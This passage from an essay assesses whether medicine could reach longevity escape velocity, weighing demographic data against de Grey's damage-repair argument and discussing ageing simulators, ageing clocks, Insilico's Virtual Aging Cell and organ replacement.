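Under the formula, the whole mortality curve moves to later ages by r/b years per year when mortality falls at a rate r. Mortality has to fall by about 2.8% a year to move the curve by four months a year, and by about 3.5% to move it by five. Bonnet and colleagues found no decline that fast in any age group. In 2018–2019, life expectancy at birth in their regions rose by an average of 55 days for men and 35 for women. So Kurzweil's starting point is probably two to four times too high, and he expects progress to more than double from there in six years.

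He limits the forecast to people who are "diligent" about their health, so a population-wide average can't refute it. But the richest 5% of Americans haven't gained four months a year either. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that this group's life expectancy had risen by about two to three months a year since 2001.

Kurzweil's earlier health forecasts have mostly been too optimistic. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019; in Japan, it was about 84 that year. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of 40. Adam Becker writes in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that "this doesn't seem to have worked out", though Kurzweil declined to be interviewed for the book. Kurzweil's forecasts about computing have been more accurate, which is a reason to take his views on AI seriously but lends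 little support to his dates for medicine.

### Olshansky's evidence and the replies

The best-known case against large gains in lifespan comes from S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago. In the late 1980s, he and his colleagues asked how far death rates would have to fall for people to live decades longer. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, Olshansky recalls that even a life expectancy of 100 looked implausible. In 1990, they predicted that life expectancy was very unlikely to exceed 85.

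In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues checked this prediction in *Nature Aging*, using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains in life expectancy had slowed nearly everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Hong Kong had the highest life expectancy of these populations, but it had just reached 85, and the researchers expected only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born there in 2019 to live to 100.

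*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* calculates how far mortality would have to fall to add one year of life expectancy. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require 9.5% lower mortality, close to the 8.3% in the simple formula. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would require 20.3% lower mortality, so the formula may underestimate the reduction needed for women. To reach a life expectancy of 110, medicine would have to eliminate most of today's major causes of death.

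In the same article, longevity researchers mostly accept the data but dispute the paper's title, which calls radical life extension "implausible" this century. De Grey says the evidence shows only that large gains need a breakthrough against ageing, and that the paper gives no reason to think one won't come. The biologist Steven Austad, who has bet Olshansky that someone alive in 2000 will live to 150, says the paper changes nothing because both men always agreed that this would take a breakthrough. Olshansky and colleagues also write that their limits "are not brick walls".

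Other demographers question whether the slowdown reflects a biological limit. Bonnet and colleagues found that gains in the longest-lived tenth of their regions held fairly steady, at about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women, while the shortest-lived regions fell behind. McCarthy and Wang (2023), in *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, found that people born between about 1900 and 1950 are putting off death to an unprecedented degree but are still too young to break longevity records.

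Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) take a gloomier view in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*. They forecast that life expectancy in the leading countries will rise 37% to 52% more slowly for people born between 1939 and 2000 than it did for those born between 1900 and 1938, and that people born in any year of the later period will live less than 100 years on average. But more than half of the slowdown is unrelated to whether medicine can treat ageing. It arises because deaths before the age of five are already so rare in rich countries that reducing them further would add little to life expectancy.

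Olshansky's evidence is therefore strong against anyone who expects existing trends to reach escape velocity, but much weaker against de Grey, who expects a new kind of treatment.

### De Grey's race between repair and damage

De Grey thinks of ageing as damage the body does to itself by staying alive. He believes medicine could repair the damage periodically, as mechanics do with a vintage car. *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, an excerpt on Edge from his 2007 book *Ending Aging*, explains why the first treatments would be incomplete. Suppose they make a 60-year-old biologically 40. Twenty years later the patient is biologically 60 again, but has only 20 years' worth of the damage the treatments can remove and 80 years' worth of the damage they can't. The same treatments might now win back only ten years, and the third round would win back even less.

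But researchers have had those 20 years to improve the treatments. De Grey argues that they only have to learn to repair the difficult damage faster than it builds up. He thinks this is much easier for people than for mice, because a mouse whose remaining life had been tripled would need better treatments within about two years.

A simplified version of de Grey's argument shows how little treatments need to improve. Suppose damage builds up evenly and treatments remove all but a fraction u of the damage a person has ever accumulated. At age A, the person carries u·A years' worth of damage. To keep that amount from growing, u must fall by a fraction 1/A each year. That is about 1.7% a year at 60, which would halve u in roughly 42 years, and only 0.8% at 120. This is close to his own estimate that the unrepairable damage must halve about every 40 years at first, and more slowly after that.

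The 1.7% and the 8.3% can describe the same progress. If a 60-year-old has one year's worth of damage removed, the total falls by one-sixtieth, or 1.7%, but their mortality falls by 8.3%, to that of a 59-year-old. De Grey therefore sees an engineering programme that has to improve by less than 2% a year, where demographers see a rate of progress that no country has come near.

His figure depends heavily on the treatments covering every kind of damage. If they leave even one kind that kills people at 110, people will die at about 110. A cure for a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age would move the mortality curve by only 3.3 years, because mortality from the other causes would keep doubling. Gaining 30 years would require cutting mortality from all causes together by 93%.

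De Grey also argues from history. People failed to fly for centuries, but after the Wright brothers' first flight, it took 24 years to reach Lindbergh's Atlantic crossing, 22 more to reach the first jet airliner and another 20 to reach Concorde. But aviation also shows that steady improvement can end long before engineers reach a physical limit, since Concorde stopped flying in 2003 and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

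### A model that fits the death statistics

Phoenix and de Grey (2007) simulated the argument in *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns*. They assumed that ageing comes mainly from molecular and cellular side effects of metabolism, which build up and interact. They checked that the model reproduced the ages at death in populations where few people die from causes unrelated to age, then added treatments, mostly ones that repair damage rather than slow it. They concluded that a plausible rate of progress could extend life indefinitely once the treatments passed a certain threshold of efficacy.

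The check is weaker than it sounds, because quite different models also fit the death statistics. One comes from Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute and is described in *Foundations of Gerophysics*, a report on a 2026 meeting. In a simple form, the amount of damage X changes as

dX/dt = ηt − βX/(X + κ) + noise.

The body produces damage at a rate ηt, which rises with age. It can remove damage no faster than β, and κ sets how much damage it takes for removal to approach that limit. Removal easily keeps up in youth but barely does later, so random surges of damage last longer and more often reach a fatal level. With only a few parameters, the model reproduces the exponential rise in death rates with age, the slowdown of that rise at very old ages, and the similar rise in many diseases.

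Two models can make the same predictions for untreated people but different ones for treated people, just as a constant protein count can't show how fast a cell makes and destroys the protein. Treatments can help tell such models apart. In Alon's model, a drug that slows the production of damage stretches the whole survival curve, while one that improves its removal makes the curve steeper. Nobody had received rejuvenation treatments, so Phoenix and de Grey had no data from treated people.

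### What a simulator of ageing would have to predict

Alon's equation is a very crude simulator of ageing. In *Molecular Systems Biology at 20*, he suggests that such models could help researchers choose drug combinations and apply results from animals to people. But the equation can't show which molecule would lower η, or what else that molecule would do to the body. To design treatments, a simulator would need to predict how a change in one kind of cell would affect a person's survival decades later.

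Small errors grow over that time. If a simulator's figure for the yearly rise in a person's risk is off by one percentage point, its estimate of the risk will be off by about 10% after ten years and nearly 50% after 40. Short experiments may also miss the slowest processes. *Measurements of damage and repair of binary health attributes in aging mice*, which also analyses data on people, found that some health problems take a large part of a lifetime to repair.

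The simulator would also have to model how a change that helps one part of the body can harm another. In 2002 Stuart Tyner and colleagues described mice with an overactive form of p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing. The mice had fewer tumours, but they aged early and died younger, probably because their tissues renewed themselves less well. Even a perfect simulator of tumour cells would have made the change look beneficial, because it would not have shown the early ageing.

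A simulator could help most with combinations of treatments. De Grey's foundation recently tested four treatments together in 1,000 mice, and he wants to test eight. Eight treatments can be combined in 256 ways, even with one dose of each and one starting age. With 100 mice per combination, a full test would take 25,600 mice. Even a simulator that ranked the combinations only roughly could save years of work.

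A simulator would have to predict aging that no one has yet lived through. Nobody is known to have lived past 122, and de Grey himself expects that repairing the known kinds of damage will reveal new ones. A simulator trained on data would have no examples of these new kinds. One built from first principles might predict them, but no one can yet simulate a single human cell that way.

### Why the checks take so long

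Lifespan studies are slow even in mice, and much slower in longer-lived animals. Two American teams began testing calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys in the late 1980s. More than 20 years later, one reported that monkeys on the diet lived longer and the other that they didn't. The teams eventually attributed much of the disagreement to differences in what the monkeys ate and when they started the diet.

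Small gains are very hard to confirm in people. A trial has to record about 5,600 deaths to have a 90% chance of detecting an 8.3% fall in mortality. If participants have a 1% risk of dying each year, that means following 100,000 people for five or six years. The trial would confirm only one year's worth of progress, and escape velocity requires that much every year.

A large rejuvenating effect would show up much sooner. If a treatment made 60-year-olds biologically 40, it would cut their risk of dying by about 82%. In a trial of 10,000 people that age, about 50 on the placebo would die in the first year, compared with nine on the treatment. Doctors would know almost at once that it worked, but they would have to wait to learn how long the benefit lasted and whether it caused cancer 15 years later. Slow validation is therefore a bigger obstacle to drugs that slow ageing than to the repair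 treatments de Grey has in mind.

### Can ageing clocks replace the wait?

An ageing clock estimates a person's biological age from measurements such as chemical marks on DNA. Steve Horvath published the best-known early version in 2013. It used 353 of these marks and was typically within four years of a person's actual age. But a clock that always matched a person's actual age would be useless for testing drugs, because no drug could change the result. Later clocks, such as GrimAge, were trained on when people died, and they predict death better.

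To substitute for measuring survival, a clock must also respond to a treatment in proportion to how much the treatment extends life. A clock can predict death without doing this. For example, GrimAge identifies people at high risk partly from the marks that smoking leaves on DNA. A drug that erased those marks would improve the reading without clearing the tar from smokers' lungs.

Different clocks can also give conflicting results for the same people. In the CALERIE trial, about 200 healthy adults were asked to eat a quarter less for two years, and they cut back by roughly half that amount. In 2023 Reem Waziry and colleagues reported that one clock showed the participants' ageing had slowed by 2% to 3%, while GrimAge and another clock showed no significant change. Nobody knows which result was right, because the participants were mostly in their thirties and forties and won't reach old age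 for decades. Measurement error used to be a problem too. Albert Higgins-Chen and colleagues found that some clocks gave results up to nine years apart when the same blood sample was measured twice, but they also found a way to remove most of the error.

Researchers could test clocks against old trials of statins and blood-pressure drugs, where they already know who lived longer, if suitable blood samples survive. A clock that predicted those outcomes would be useful, though it might still fail on drugs that work differently. Until then, a simulator that searches for drugs to lower a clock's reading is likely to run into the optimizer's curse, where some of the drugs it selects lower the reading without helping patients.

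### Insilico's Virtual Aging Cell

Insilico Medicine, which developed the lung drug rentosertib, has started building a simulator for ageing. Ji Jingjie (2026), in *AI虚拟细胞上线，探索衰老破解之道*, reports that the company put up a concept page and an interactive preview of its Virtual Aging Cell in August. Despite the name, it is meant to cover everything from molecules to organs and whole populations, using more than 30 AI agents.

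A researcher enters a species, a tissue, an age, a state of health and an intervention such as a drug. The system returns a hypothesis about which pathways would change and how the cell's state and biological age might shift, with a measure of confidence. Biological age is also an input, so a researcher can compare the same drug in young and old cells. Including age is sensible because most AI virtual cells ignore it. But Ji notes that organs age at different speeds and that different methods give different biological ages, so the system's main output has the same weakness as the clocks.

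So far the laboratory evidence comes from one of the models it is built on, Precious3GPT. Insilico says that eight of the 22 anti-ageing compounds this model proposed were active in the company's automated laboratory, either changing signs of ageing in cells or removing senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and can inflame the tissue around them. As with CellGemma's compounds, the success rate is hard to judge without a comparison group, and results in cells don't show that an animal would live longer.

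Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that users should treat the system's answers as strong hypotheses, not causal facts, and that they can tell the two apart only by testing new predictions. Insilico could run such a test by publishing forecasts for mouse lifespan studies already under way, as the SIRIUS team did for the inclisiran trial.

### Repairing and replacing without a full model

De Grey doesn't think medicine needs a simulator of ageing. In MIT Technology Review's *Undoing aging with molecular and cellular damage repair*, he argues that researchers can ignore how metabolism causes damage and how damage causes disease. He says they only need a list of the kinds of damage, which they can get by comparing old people with young ones. His list has seven categories, including lost cells, cells that don't die when they should, and waste that builds up inside and outside cells.

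Alzheimer's disease has provided a partial test. The antibody lecanemab removes amyloid, a protein that accumulates in patients' brains. In a large trial reported in 2022, it cleared most of the amyloid but slowed mental decline by only 27% over 18 months, and about one patient in eight had swelling in the brain. De Grey could reasonably reply that the patients had other damage that nobody repaired. But the result shows that doctors can't learn from a list of damage which items matter most, or what harm removing them will do.

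His own experiment is a more direct test. In 2004 he thought that researchers with about $100 million a year could probably treble the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years. He never had that much money, and nobody has done it. *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* (de Grey, 2025) reports the results of the 1,000-mouse study, which combined the drug rapamycin with three repair treatments: telomerase gene therapy, a drug against senescent cells, and bone marrow from young mice. Females that received all four lived longest, but the results for males were messier, and some treated groups did worse than untreated mice for the first year.

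The gain was about four months, roughly what rapamycin or calorie restriction can achieve alone when started at that age. The mice had about a year left, so their remaining life grew by a third instead of tripling. De Grey believes that a large effect requires fixing many more kinds of damage at once, so he wants to try eight treatments. He may be right, but the next study could show that the benefits level off.

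Replacing organs requires even less understanding. Surgeons need to know how to connect a new part to the body, but not how everything inside it works, as Chinen points out in *How many countries of geniuses will it take to end death?* They already replace hips, kidneys and hearts, and since 2024 a few living patients have received kidneys from gene-edited pigs. The brain is the main difficulty. The biologist Jean Hébert, who now works at the US research agency ARPA-H, has proposed replacing it a little at a time with young tissue, so that the rest of the brain can take over each part's functions before that part is removed. Nobody has shown that a person's memories would survive this.

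Replacing body parts other than the brain could still add many years of life. Suppose diseases of the brain cause 15% of deaths at every age and surgeons could prevent all the others. Each person's risk of death would fall to that of someone about 22 years younger, then continue to double every eight years. That falls far short of escape velocity, but it is the kind of first step de Grey's argument requires, since it would give researchers two more decades to work on the brain.

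Early gains generally give people more time to wait for slow research. Suppose each generation of treatments has to build on results from the one before. If a generation takes 12 years to develop and test, it has to give people at least 12 extra years, which requires cutting mortality at every age by about 65%. If a simulator eliminated the five years of research before human trials, seven extra years would be enough, which requires a cut of about 45%. Statins, among the most successful drugs ever given to older people, typically cut deaths from all causes by about 10%, which adds a little over one year of life.
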